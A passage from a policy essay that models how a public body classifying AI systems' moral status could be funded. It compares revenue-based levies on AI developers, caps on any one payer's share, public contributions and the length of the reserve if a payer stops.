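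Larger companies would make more difference. Suppose three more developers joined, each with $14 billion in AI revenue, which is another invented figure. Anthropic's share would fall to 45 per cent. A cap could reduce it further, with the other payers covering the difference:

| | No cap | 30% cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ($68bn) | $27.2m | $18m | $12m |
| OpenAI ($40bn) | $16m | $18m | $12m |
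| Each of three others ($14bn) | $5.6m | $8m | $12m |
| Reserve lasts if the largest payer stops | 26 months | 40 months | 60 months |
| Reserve lasts if Anthropic and OpenAI both stop | 17 months | 20 months | 30 months |

The 20 per cent cap that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose gives the longest cover, but with five payers, all of them would have to pay the same amount. A developer with $14 billion in revenue would pay 0.086 per cent of it, almost five times Anthropic's rate. The smaller companies would reasonably complain that they were subsidising the market leader. A 30 per cent cap is a better compromise. The three others would still pay more than twice Anthropic's rate, but the cap would add 14 months of cover.

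A 20 per cent cap cannot work with only two payers, because together they could supply just $24 million, leaving $36 million to come from others. Rosenbacke and colleagues would look to asset owners, but many of these own shares in AI developers and would be hurt by the same high classifications. Counting them separately would make the payers look more varied than they are.

Businesses that use AI have more mixed interests, and Kalkar and colleagues want them to contribute as the market for evaluation grows. If 12,000 of them paid $1,000 each, they would raise $12 million and Anthropic's bill would fall to $30.2 million. The reserve would then last almost 24 months without Anthropic. But collecting thousands of small payments costs money, and some of these businesses would also want low classifications.

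If all the developers refuse to pay at the same time, no cap protects the body. Its reserve then lasts 12 months, whether there are two developers or five.

### How much public money?

Public money helps because a legislature and a developer are less likely to stop paying for the same reason. An equal split is not the best one in the example, because it makes the legislature the largest payer, with half the budget. If developers paid by revenue, the safest split would make the public share equal to Anthropic's:

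Public share = 0.63 ÷ (1 + 0.63) = 39%

The legislature and Anthropic would each pay about $23 million and OpenAI about $14 million. The reserve would last 31 months if either the legislature or Anthropic stopped paying. Under an equal split, it would last 38 months without Anthropic but only 24 without the legislature.

A legislature could do slightly better by charging each developer a third of the budget and paying the last third itself, so that the body could run for 36 months after losing any one payer. But OpenAI would pay as much as Anthropic despite having much less revenue. These formulas also assume that every payer is equally likely to stop paying. In a state that had already voted to deny AI systems moral status, a large share of public money would make the body less secure, so a higher levy and a reserve that lawmakers couldn't easily reach would be better.

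### Should developers bear the whole cost?

One objection to any public funding is that taxpayers should not pay to assess products from which companies profit. Kalkar and colleagues make this case for safety checks, arguing that companies should pay, rather than users, because companies create the risks and earn the profits. The researchers also cite the economist Steven Shavell's work on safety regulation. A company that does something risky usually knows more about the danger than anyone else, but may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. Making the company fund independent checks would produce some of the missing information.

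The fairness argument is strong for a status body too. Developers create the need for classification by building AI systems, and they can plainly afford to pay 0.056 per cent of their revenue. If they passed the cost on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by about one cent.

Shavell's argument gives only limited support to a levy based on revenue. A company takes more care when carelessness costs it more, but this levy would charge careful and careless developers at the same rate. The duties that follow from a classification, and the penalties for breaking them, would do more to change developers' behaviour, and developers should bear those costs. The body gets the missing information through its legal right to examine the systems, which it would have whoever paid its staff.

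The public also has reasons to contribute. Wrong classifications could harm people and animals as well as AI systems, so the body's accuracy benefits everybody. Funding half of the budget, $30 million, would cost less than ten cents per American per year.

A legislature could still make developers bear the full cost without leaving the body fully dependent on them. It could charge them $60 million, send half directly to the body and half to the Treasury, and have the Treasury pay the body $30 million. Taxpayers would lose nothing overall as long as developers paid. If Anthropic withheld its whole bill, the body would lose only $18.9 million a year because the Treasury would absorb the rest, and the reserve would last 38 months, the same as under an equal split.

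Developers could reasonably fear, as drug companies once did, that the Treasury would keep the money. The law should make the Treasury's payment automatic and refund that half of the levy in any year when the payment does not arrive. The refund would stop the government from profiting by withholding the payment and give developers a reason to complain as well, though it would not replace the body's lost income.
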